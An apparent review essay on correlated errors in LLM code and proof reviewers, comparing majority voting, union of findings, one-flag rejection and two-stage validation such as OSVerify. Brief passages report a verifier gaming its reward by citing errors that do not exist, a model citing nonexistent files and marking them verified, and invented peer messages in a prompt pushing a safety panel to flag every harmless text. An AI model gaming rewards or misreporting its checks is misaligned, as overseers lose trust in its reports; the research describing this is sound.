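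Repeated runs of one model should agree on wrong answers mostly because each run draws from the same probabilities. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They estimated how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers in five open models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. They could explain the rest by letting the model's preferences vary between batches of answers. The experiment doesn't show why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

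Different models also struggle with the same items. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models label texts as safe or unsafe. On average, a model wrongly flagged 36.4% of the harmless texts. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the six would have flagged only 8.6%. The majority actually flagged 21.6%, and Hu and Qu attribute the excess to shared difficulty.

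Training can give models the same misconception. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from models that never communicated, lists training data, architecture and alignment methods among the things that models share. In code review, for example, a reviewer may report that a function doesn't exist because it is too new to appear in the training data, and so may any other reviewer whose data ends at about the same time. When Song had models from other developers review work by Claude Opus 4.6, a keyword search identified 136 of their 1,995 false findings as claims that a feature or tool did not exist.

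In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, two models choosing among those options at random would agree 33% of the time. Across pairs of 71 models, the average was 60%. In a second set of answers from 349 models, mostly to questions with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

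Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even across companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two accurate models that both give the right answer would then count as sharing an error. Still, choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models are different. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

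The prompt can also cause every reviewer to fail. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave five models the same instructions and the same 150 code changes. Sixteen of the changes had performance problems, such as a loop that sends a separate database query for every record. Four models found none of them, and the fifth found 4.5%. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the diffs, which don't show how much data the program handles or how it runs in practice. Misleading text in a prompt can do even more damage. When Hu and Qu added a message in which six invented peers called a harmless text unsafe, the majority flagged every harmless text.

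These causes affect missed errors and false findings differently. There is only one way to miss an error, so shared difficulty is enough to make omissions coincide. False findings can differ in countless ways, so they coincide only if something draws the reviewers to the same one. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, separates the two effects for a panel of M models that answer questions. If s is the probability that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer, then:

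P(all M agree on that wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M are wrong)

If four models are all wrong on the same 10% of questions and s is 0.5, they all give the same wrong answer on only 0.6% of questions. With a yes-or-no verdict, s is 1, so they agree on all 10%. In Liu's panel of four models, all four gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 competition mathematics problems, 3.0% of graduate science questions, and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

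### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of truly independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones. The calculation starts by scoring each judgment 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between two reviewers' scores across many items is called φ (phi):

φ = [P(both wrong) − P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)] / √[P(A wrong) × P(A right) × P(B wrong) × P(B right)]

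If two reviewers are each wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, we should expect both to be wrong on 9% of items. If both are wrong on 17% instead, the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.08/0.21, or 0.38. φ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the reviewers are wrong on exactly the same items.

Now take k reviewers whose scores all have variance v, with the same φ between every pair. The sum of their scores has k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of φv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average:

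variance = v × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The average of m independent scores has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

As k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, so with a φ of 0.5, a panel of any size has at most two effective votes. The formula doesn't show what causes the correlation. In the example with catch rates of 0.9 and 0.3, φ across the whole set of errors is 0.375, entirely because the errors differ in difficulty. The formula also measures how stable the panel's average is, not whether its majority is right.

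### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority choice of 100 human annotators served as the correct label. The average φ was 0.391:

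9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

At the same φ, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

Kohli also simulated nine judges who made the same kinds of mistakes as the real judges, at the same rates, but independently. The simulation used separate error rates for pairs on which the annotators disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51 pairs, they all chose the same wrong label.

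Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a choice between two explanations (AlphaNLI) and on a choice between two chatbot answers (RewardBench):

| Task | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
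| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge practically tied with the panel on the first task and beat it on three others. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a user needs labeled examples to know which judge is best. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

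Giving better judges more weight hardly helped. On the MNLI pairs, weighting by accuracy raised Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights came from labeled data. A statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates without labels scored 70.7%, below the plain majority. Across the four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction. A third method, which set the weights from the correlations, closed 21% on RewardBench but fell below the plain majority on AlphaNLI. Weighting can't supply a correct answer that nearly all the judges missed.

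Kohli argues that difficulty explains little of the shortfall, because the independent simulation already accounted for it. But the simulation measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a sentence that people find easy may be hard for language models. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings, since a third of the pairs were drawn from those with the most disagreement among annotators. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

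These tasks ask for labels, and every judge answers the same question about every item. A reviewer searching for defects decides what to look at and what to report, so neither the 2.18 nor the ceiling of 2.6 applies directly to code review. Estimating φ for a panel of reviewers also requires using their errors rather than their votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, but the calculation seems to use the models' answers. If so, it also counts agreement on correct answers as correlation, and 1.6 is probably too low.

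### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the programs' outputs are put to a majority vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities who worked without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

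In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. The programs differed in agent, model and programming language, and each ran on the same million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

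Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. One unusually bad program accounts for more than half of all individual failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The shared mistake was harder to remove, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting can therefore be worthwhile when errors are correlated, mainly because it protects against a reviewer that makes unusual mistakes.

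### Adding a reviewer from another developer

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026) tests model diversity on an actual search for defects. It covers 900 review sessions on the 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors. The 360 sessions from the earlier study of fresh contexts used Claude Opus 4.6, which had also generated the artifacts. The other 540 used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

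Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the share of all their distinct findings that appear in both. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while Opus shared 37% to 46% with models from other developers. The difference suggests that the models have partly different blind spots. But overlap also depends on how many findings each review has. If one review has 10 findings and the other has 20, their overlap can't exceed 50%.

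The more practical measure is how many planted errors at least one of two reviews finds:

| Two fresh reviews | Planted errors found | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and Opus | 64 (42.7%) | 150 |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 (52.4%) | 145 |
| Opus and GPT-5.4, same artifacts as the row above | 82 (56.6%) | 145 |

The mixed pair beat two Opus reviews (p = 0.006). Opus found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs. The main comparison uses the best run, but that choice doesn't change the ranking, because every mixed pair found more errors than every pair of Opus reviews.

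Replacing the second Opus review with GPT-5.4 makes the pair more varied, but it also adds a reviewer that may be better. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. A fairer test of variety compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. The mixed pair's advantage in that comparison was only 4.1 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3), so mixing may help a little or not at all. Separating the effect of variety from the effect of a better reviewer would require reviewers from different developers that find equally many errors alone.

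The models may differ in more than overall ability. With the same prompt, Opus had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 29.8%) but a lower one on documents (24.5% against 40.7%). Song did not test these differences for significance.

The published counts also give a rough estimate of φ for a real search. Opus and GPT-5.4 found 35 of the same errors. Independent reviews with the same totals would have shared about 24. That gives a φ of 0.31, which makes the two reviews worth about 1.5 votes. The estimate comes from one pair of runs and includes the effect of shared difficulty. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only two errors, from 85 to 87, and all three models missed another 63.

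These totals count errors found by at least one reviewer. Song did not test a majority vote across models, and requiring both reviewers to agree would have kept only 35 of the 85.

### When voting makes a shared mistake more certain

If most runs make the same mistake, a majority vote makes it more often than a single run does. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) looked for this effect in models' judgments of worked solutions to linear equations. Some solutions contained valid but unusual steps. For example, a solution to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 might begin by doubling both sides. The models had to judge whether the final answer was correct and whether every step was valid, and to locate the first error, if any.

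OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B often treated an unfamiliar step as an error. It rejected 75.6% of the valid solutions with unusual steps when sampled once, and 81.4% by majority vote over seven samples. When it judged only the final answers of unusual solutions, including some solutions with real errors, its accuracy fell from 76.3% with one sample to 32.0% with the majority vote.

Voting can't account for all of that fall. The single answers came from deterministic runs, while the votes came from random samples at temperature 0.3. If the majority of seven independent votes is right only 32.0% of the time, the binomial formula implies that single samples are right at most about 46% of the time, whatever the mix of easy and hard solutions. At least 30 of the 44 lost points must therefore have another cause. Random sampling may have made the judgments worse, or more answers may have been in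 the wrong format, which the researchers counted as errors. The earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues is clearer evidence of amplification because it took different numbers of votes from the same runs.

Training on similar solutions changed the result for another model, Qwen3-14B, which then located the first error in 44.9% of unusual solutions with a single answer and in 81.7% with seven votes. The same difference in sampling complicates this comparison, but voting should help once a model is usually right.

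### Which changes make errors differ

There is little evidence that superficial changes to the input, such as reordering or rewording it, reduce shared errors. Cursor never published a test of Bugbot's shuffled diffs. In the nearest experiment, Kohli reversed the order of the labels, and the panel's effective votes went from 2.18 to 2.15. Rewording the prompt gave 2.17, as did raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the number to 1.94. But Kohli made each change for all nine judges at once. Giving each judge a different version, which is closer to what Bugbot did, might work better.

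Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, did test mixed prompts, though for writing programs rather than reviewing them. Twelve models solved 224 contest problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers then formed groups of three programs and compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

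| What varied | Share of the possible gain, all three the same | Share of the possible gain, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% |

Mixing prompts barely helped, even though one prompt style asked for unconventional solutions. Programs with the same flaw can also fail in different ways. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw.

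Asking reviewers to take different roles may change what they find more than rewording their instructions does. In a small security audit, Song had three models examine two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Two roles played by the same model shared an average of 23% of their findings, and two models in the same role shared 15%. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, and Song gives no figure for repeated runs of the same model in the same role, so some of the differences may be random.

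Song also tested whether reviewers do better when they can't see the user's original request, since it might bias them towards the author's reading of the task. Without the request, F1 rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these changes for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as empty reviews. These results are weak support for hiding requirements that a reviewer may need.

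Replacing repeated runs with different models is better supported by evidence. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, it raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 27% to 44%. Liu compared ways of choosing among 12 answers from one Qwen model. On 30 competition problems, the most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer favored by a panel of four different models was right 56.7% of the time. On graduate science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 points and not significant. Liu also reports that mixed panels were more accurate than repeated samples when their members were equally accurate, a control that Song's comparison lacked.

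Kohli found that models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families (0.44 against 0.39). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. These results need not contradict those of Nogueira and Liu, who compared different models with repeated runs of one model. Using a second model instead of rerunning the first can help a good deal, even if it matters less which company made the second model. The second model also has to be good enough. In the programming experiment, the best mixed pair was 97% reliable, while its stronger member was 98% reliable alone.

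New evidence seems to correct a unanimous panel's mistakes better than new instructions do. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight answers all agreed. Between 13% and 22% of these answers were wrong, depending on the test. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved documents with evidence against the answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Irrelevant documents overturned about 1% of the wrong ones, so the content mattered.

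Most of the wrong answers remained even after this, and medical questions are very different from code. But running a program can often provide stronger evidence than a document can. For example, one test of `business_days` on an ordinary working week reveals that its loop ends too early, however many reviewers missed the error.

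## When a majority vote throws away real errors

A majority vote finds a real error only if most reviewers report it, and in real code many errors have a single finder. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, examined two months of code reviews at one software team. Between two and four models reviewed each of 18 artifacts without seeing each other's work. A person then reconciled their lists into a set of 154 confirmed defects, and more than half of these came from only one reviewer:

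| Reviewers who reported the defect | Defects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 56.5% |
| 2 | 43 | 27.9% |
| 3 | 10 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 14 | 9.1% |

A majority is two votes on a panel of two or three, and three votes on a panel of four. A majority vote would have discarded the 87 defects that only one reviewer found, plus any that only two of four reviewers reported. At most 67 of the 154 defects (44%) would have remained. A single review found on average 51% of the defects in the artifacts it covered, so the team would have done up to three extra reviews and ended up with fewer real defects identified than from one.

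A majority vote would have discarded some serious errors. On one artifact, an OpenAI model reported two defects, one at the highest severity level, while two other models found nothing wrong.

The answer key consists almost entirely of errors that at least one model found, so the recall figures are too high. Claude models were among the reviewers, and a Claude model also drafted the key, which the maintainers only partly checked against the code. More importantly, Stone doesn't report how many findings the team rejected, so the data show how many real errors a vote would lose but not how many false findings it would remove. Some findings were certainly false, since one model repeatedly cited files that didn't exist and marked the claims as verified.

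The study estimates that a second provider raises coverage from 33.6% to 57.1%, but part of this increase comes from covering more artifacts, because a provider scores zero on every artifact it didn't review. Alibaba's Qwen found 51% of the defects in the artifacts it reviewed but is counted as finding 29% in this estimate.

Reviews can find security flaws even less often. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code contained a use-after-free, an error where a program uses memory it has already released. Heelan had found it by hand and wanted to know how often o3 would find it.

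Eight runs reported the flaw, 66 reported no bug, and 28 gave false alarms (the published counts add up to 102). A majority vote on the verdict would have cleared the code, and one on the findings would have discarded all eight correct reports. If each review has an 8% chance of catching an error, Bugbot's original rule, which required at least two of eight reviews to report it, would catch it 13% of the time, compared with 49% for keeping every finding from all eight reviews.

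Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. Only one run found the known flaw. But the other runs' output included a report of a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, in the code that logs users off. Heelan doesn't say how many runs reported it, and puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. The discovery depended on a person reading reports that a majority vote would have discarded.

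Even the correct reports differed on the fix. Heelan's fix for the first flaw was to clear the pointer after releasing the memory. Some of o3's reports suggested the same, while others explained that a second connection could still use the memory in the short gap between the two steps. A program that kept only the most common advice from these reports might have chosen the inadequate fix.

Newer models should find this flaw more often than o3 did. But there will be other flaws that they catch only 8% of the time, and extra reviews are most useful for those.

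### Rejecting on a single flag

If a real error often gets only one report, one report could be enough to act on. As the threshold formula implies, this makes sense when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. Huang and colleagues, who reject a proof if any of several parallel checks finds a flaw, call this pessimistic verification. They tested three versions:

- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof.
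- The vertical version cuts the proof into short chunks and assigns each chunk to a reviewer, who also sees the full proof.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as a check finds a flaw. Three levels take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

On 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, adding votes to a majority rule barely changed performance, while adding checks to the one-flag rule steadily improved it. With GPT-5 mini, the progressive version raised balanced F1 from 0.780 to 0.849. Based on the published rates, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 68% to 84%, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

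| GPT-5 mini | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.78 | $0.0060 |
| One-flag rule, 12 checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | $0.0714 |
| One-flag rule, progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | $0.0143 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the one-flag rule, since 12 plain checks did slightly better than the progressive version. Dividing the proof mainly saves money, because proofs with obvious errors fail the first check and only those that pass need a closer reading.

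A rule this strict will reject some sound proofs. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which a model had rejected a proof that the human graders had marked as correct:

| Model | Serious error that the graders had missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

GPT-5 had found a real error in 18 of its 20 supposed false rejections, although nine of those errors were small enough that a lenient grader would have let them pass. For Qwen3-30B, 18 of the 20 rejections were baseless. The researchers classified these cases themselves and had an interest in the outcome, but the difference between the models is too large to be explained by subjective judgment.

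Qwen's balanced F1 still rose from 0.52 to 0.79, because its single checks had let so many flawed proofs through. Whether a one-flag rule suits a weak reviewer therefore depends on what happens to the sound work it rejects. Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro revise its solution each time their checks rejected it. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 13 of 42 points without checks, 17 with 12 plain checks per round, and 22 with progressive checks, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the plain ones. In a second test on harder problems, some correct solutions got worse during revision.

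The risk grows with the number of checks. If each of 12 independent checks wrongly rejects a sound proof 1% of the time, the one-flag rule rejects it 11% of the time. At 5% per check, the rule rejects it 46% of the time. Real checks repeat their mistakes, which lowers this risk because several false flags on the same proof have the same effect as one. GPT-5 mini rejected about 8% of the supposedly sound proofs with one check and 14% with the progressive version, whereas seven independent checks at the single-check rate would have rejected 43%.

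A low threshold therefore needs reviewers that make few false findings, and code reviewers often make too many. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that models frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In Dong's experiment, accepting an objection from any one of eight readings flagged 16% of the correct programs. A team that blocked every flagged change would soon stop using the tool.

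### Putting a filter behind the flags

Pseudo-formal verification keeps the one-flag rule but makes each check narrower and filters the flags. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite a proof as a series of small blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, all in ordinary language. The procedure then runs as follows:

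1. A model checks each block separately, taking the results it relies on as given.
2. A second step, the calibrator, reads all the reported errors and decides which are serious enough to count.
3. The whole procedure runs k times, and the proof fails if any run rejects it.

In one example, a proof showed that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. This slip is easy to overlook in a long proof, but easier to notice in a block, where the premise is next to the conclusion.

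On the olympiad-style proofs of Hard2Verify, eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof than eight ordinary checks, and both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

A smaller test used GPT-5.5 to check 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One ordinary check found 54% of the errors, and repeating it added almost nothing. One run of the block method found 66% at about the same precision, and further runs raised this to 71%. The exact gap is uncertain with so few errors, but changing what a reviewer looks at can apparently reveal errors that reruns keep missing.

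Filtering out false error reports is also useful when training a verifier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a loophole in rewarding a model only for giving a proof the right score. The model can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by citing errors that don't exist. The remedy is meta-verification, in which another model checks whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. A vote on verdicts has the same loophole because it doesn't check the errors behind each verdict.

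### Voting on one stated error

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate searching for errors from judging each one. Their method, OSVerify, is for when models submit many proofs, few are valid, and experts have time to read only some of them. Rejecting a valid proof is a serious mistake, so they first limit the share of valid proofs the method may reject, then measure how many invalid ones it rejects within that limit.

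The method has five steps:

1. Divide the solution in two, and divide each part again if it is long enough.
2. Ask a proposer to look for errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full text in view.
3. Give each proposed error to a validator, along with the problem and the solution. The validator labels the error not real, minor or substantial, and does so 16 times in independent runs.
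4. Score each error by the share of "substantial" votes, and give the solution the highest score among its errors.
5. Reject the solution if its score reaches a threshold.

The scoring rule is:

score = max over proposed errors e of P(validator calls e substantial)

The maximum fits the problem because one fatal error invalidates a proof, and many weak suspicions are not equivalent to a strong one.

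For the `business_days` function, the proposer might report that the loop ends early, along with the imaginary TypeError. Suppose the validator calls the loop error substantial in 15 of 16 votes and the TypeError substantial in 2 of 16. The function's score is 15/16, so the function fails. If someone fixes the loop and the proposer then reports only the TypeError, the score falls to 2/16 and the function passes.

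This design still uses voting, but all 16 voters answer the same question about the same line. Failing to mention an error therefore doesn't count as a vote against it, and no program has to match the voters' wording. A model that reports the early end of the loop in only 30% of its reviews may confirm it nearly every time once the prompt points to `day < end`. Condorcet's condition, a better than even chance of being right, is much easier to meet when voters check a stated error than when they search for errors.

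Nie and colleagues tested this assumption on research-level proofs with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. When the model voted on whole solutions, an invalid solution received more rejections than a valid one about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. When it voted on proposed errors, a substantial error outscored a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. The gap is large, although the two tasks differ and GPT-6 Astra, rather than a person, decided which proposed errors were substantial.

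The main experiment compared OSVerify with several voting rules over 16 judgments of the whole solution. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could wrongly reject no more than 5% of valid ones:

| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any of 16 judgments rejects | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Reject if all 16 reject | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
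| Vote with the best threshold | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Putnam100 contains 108 solutions to problems from an American university competition, and FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to research problems. The voting row uses the threshold that worked best on the test proofs, so an ordinary majority vote that respects the limit couldn't have done better.

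The one-flag rule got zeros because it rejected too many valid proofs, and the researchers score any rule that breaks the limit as if it had accepted everything. This is compatible with the success of pessimistic verification, because Huang and colleagues set no such limit and their progressive checks rejected 14% of supposedly sound proofs. The rule's performance also depends on the reviewer. With GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, it stayed within the limit and rejected 82.9% of invalid proofs, as many as the best vote.

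Of the figures in the table, the 89.6% probably overstates performance the most. The valid Putnam proofs are official solutions and models wrote the invalid ones, so a validator trained on other Putnam proofs may have learned to tell them apart by style. On FirstProof-Eval, training added only 4 points, and on Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the solutions, it added nothing. OSVerify without training beat the best vote on all three sets, which is stronger evidence for the two-stage design.

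Choosing thresholds on the test proofs also makes the results look better than a user could expect. In a more realistic test, Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. For the 5% target, OSVerify required all 16 votes for an error, and it rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones. No threshold for voting on whole solutions met this target, so that method rejected nothing. With a 10% target, OSVerify required 15 votes and rejected 47 invalid proofs, while whole-solution voting rejected 17.

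So a bare majority is the wrong rule even here, at least when wrong rejections do serious harm. Each extra proposal adds another chance of rejecting a valid proof, and only a high threshold keeps that risk low.

Extra compute alone doesn't explain the difference. Raising the number of whole-solution votes from 16 to 64 changed the share of invalid Putnam proofs rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% in a separate run. When each method used about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting rejected 41.4%, OSVerify rejected 86.2%, and the version with the trained validator rejected 94.8%. Nie and colleagues picked the best settings for each budget after seeing the results, but they did so for all three methods.

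For the experts, these percentages translate into reading time. If a share p of the submitted proofs is valid, the method rejects a share R of the invalid ones, and it wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, then:

proofs read per valid proof found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (0.95 × p)

If 1 proof in 100 is valid, an expert would read about 65 proofs for each valid one with voting, 32 with OSVerify and 12 with the trained validator. These estimates use the Putnam figures from the table.

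The validator can also run after another search method. When Nie and colleagues added it to Barkallah's block checks on Hard2Verify, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 89.6% to 94.4% with wrong rejections limited to 5%, and from 0% to 92.6% with none allowed.

Nie and colleagues also tried OSVerify with stronger models on current research. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. Experts confirmed the errors, although the papers' main results still held. In a draft on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. This is only one case of a structured search succeeding where repeated rounds failed, and they don't report how many false alarms the experts had to read.

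### Union, majority and two-stage checking compared

No experiment has compared all three rules on the same lists of code findings, but the earlier example of three weak reviewers, with 5 real errors and 20 possible false findings, gives an idea of the trade-offs. Suppose a validator judges a stated finding correctly 80% of the time, whether the finding is real or false. Taking the majority of three independent votes, it accepts 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones. The expected results are:

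| Rule | Real errors kept | False findings kept | Precision | Recall | Validation calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 majority | 0.52 | 0.56 | 48% | 10% | 0 |
| Union | 2.44 | 5.42 | 31% | 49% | 0 |
| Union, then three votes on each finding | 2.19 | 0.56 | 80% | 44% | about 24 |

The two-stage rule keeps about four times as many real errors as the majority vote and just as few false findings. But it requires extra compute for validation calls, each of which must process the finding and enough of the artifact to judge it.

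Those calls can use as many tokens as the search. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution: 52,000 to divide it, 44,000 to propose errors and 92,000 to validate them. The proposer raised only 3.4 errors per solution, so most of the validation tokens came from asking about each error 16 times. A looser limit on wrong rejections requires fewer votes. On FirstProof-Eval, gains mostly leveled off after relatively few votes when the limit was 10%. But when no wrong rejections were allowed, going from 10 to 30 votes raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%.

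A majority vote over whole reviews remains a reasonable low-compute filter when reviewers catch most of the errors that matter and their false findings rarely repeat. The union suits a user who can dismiss false findings quickly, as Heelan could with an expert's knowledge of ksmbd. Validation is the better choice when real errors are rare and each false alarm takes somebody's time. Using most of the votes on findings with only one or two reports also makes sense, because those are the least certain.

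But the 80% in the example is an average, and a validator, like a reviewer, can be consistently wrong about a particular finding. The validator therefore needs at least as much context as the reviewer had. OSVerify also prompts the validator to restate the exact claim being challenged and to check that any counterexample meets all of the claim's conditions, which should catch objections to claims the text doesn't make.

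A validator also cannot recover an error that the proposer missed. On Hard2Verify, when the proposer found an error in an invalid proof, the untrained validator nearly always confirmed one, so training the validator could add little. Rejecting more invalid proofs would require a better search for errors.

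## When longer or repeated work by one reviewer is the better purchase

If most reviews miss an error, neither a vote nor a validator can do much to catch it, so a user may gain more by improving the reviewer. The reviewer can reason for longer before answering, go over the same artifact again, or return after somebody has run tests or repaired the work. There is good evidence for longer reasoning, but the evidence for further rounds is mixed. Much of it comes from problem-solving tasks, where success means a better answer rather than a better list of errors.

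### Longer reasoning in a single review

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had models label each step of a competition solution as correct or incorrect. OpenAI's models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much working they write before they answer. Raising it improved balanced F1 considerably:

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
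| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | ≈76 | 85.8 |

The researchers then tried to match the 20B model's high-effort score by voting. They collected 32 low-effort reviews of each solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority label for each step. The score stayed close to that of a single low-effort review, however many votes they counted.

This is to be expected if short reviews usually miss some of the errors. In the earlier example with catch rates of 0.9 for easy errors and 0.3 for hard ones, one review catches 60% of all errors. A majority of 15 independent reviews catches nearly all the easy errors but only 5% of the hard ones, or about 52% overall. If longer reasoning raises the 0.3 to 0.6, a single long review catches 75%. Pandit and colleagues add that the steps of a proof must be checked in order, so more time on each step helps more than several "rushed"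 judgments.

The comparison doesn't cover every use of parallel reviews. The researchers tested voting only on the 20B model, and they don't report whether 16 short reviews used more or fewer tokens than one long review. Majority voting also works poorly when reviewers miss most errors, so the one-flag rule that worked for Huang and colleagues might have done better here.

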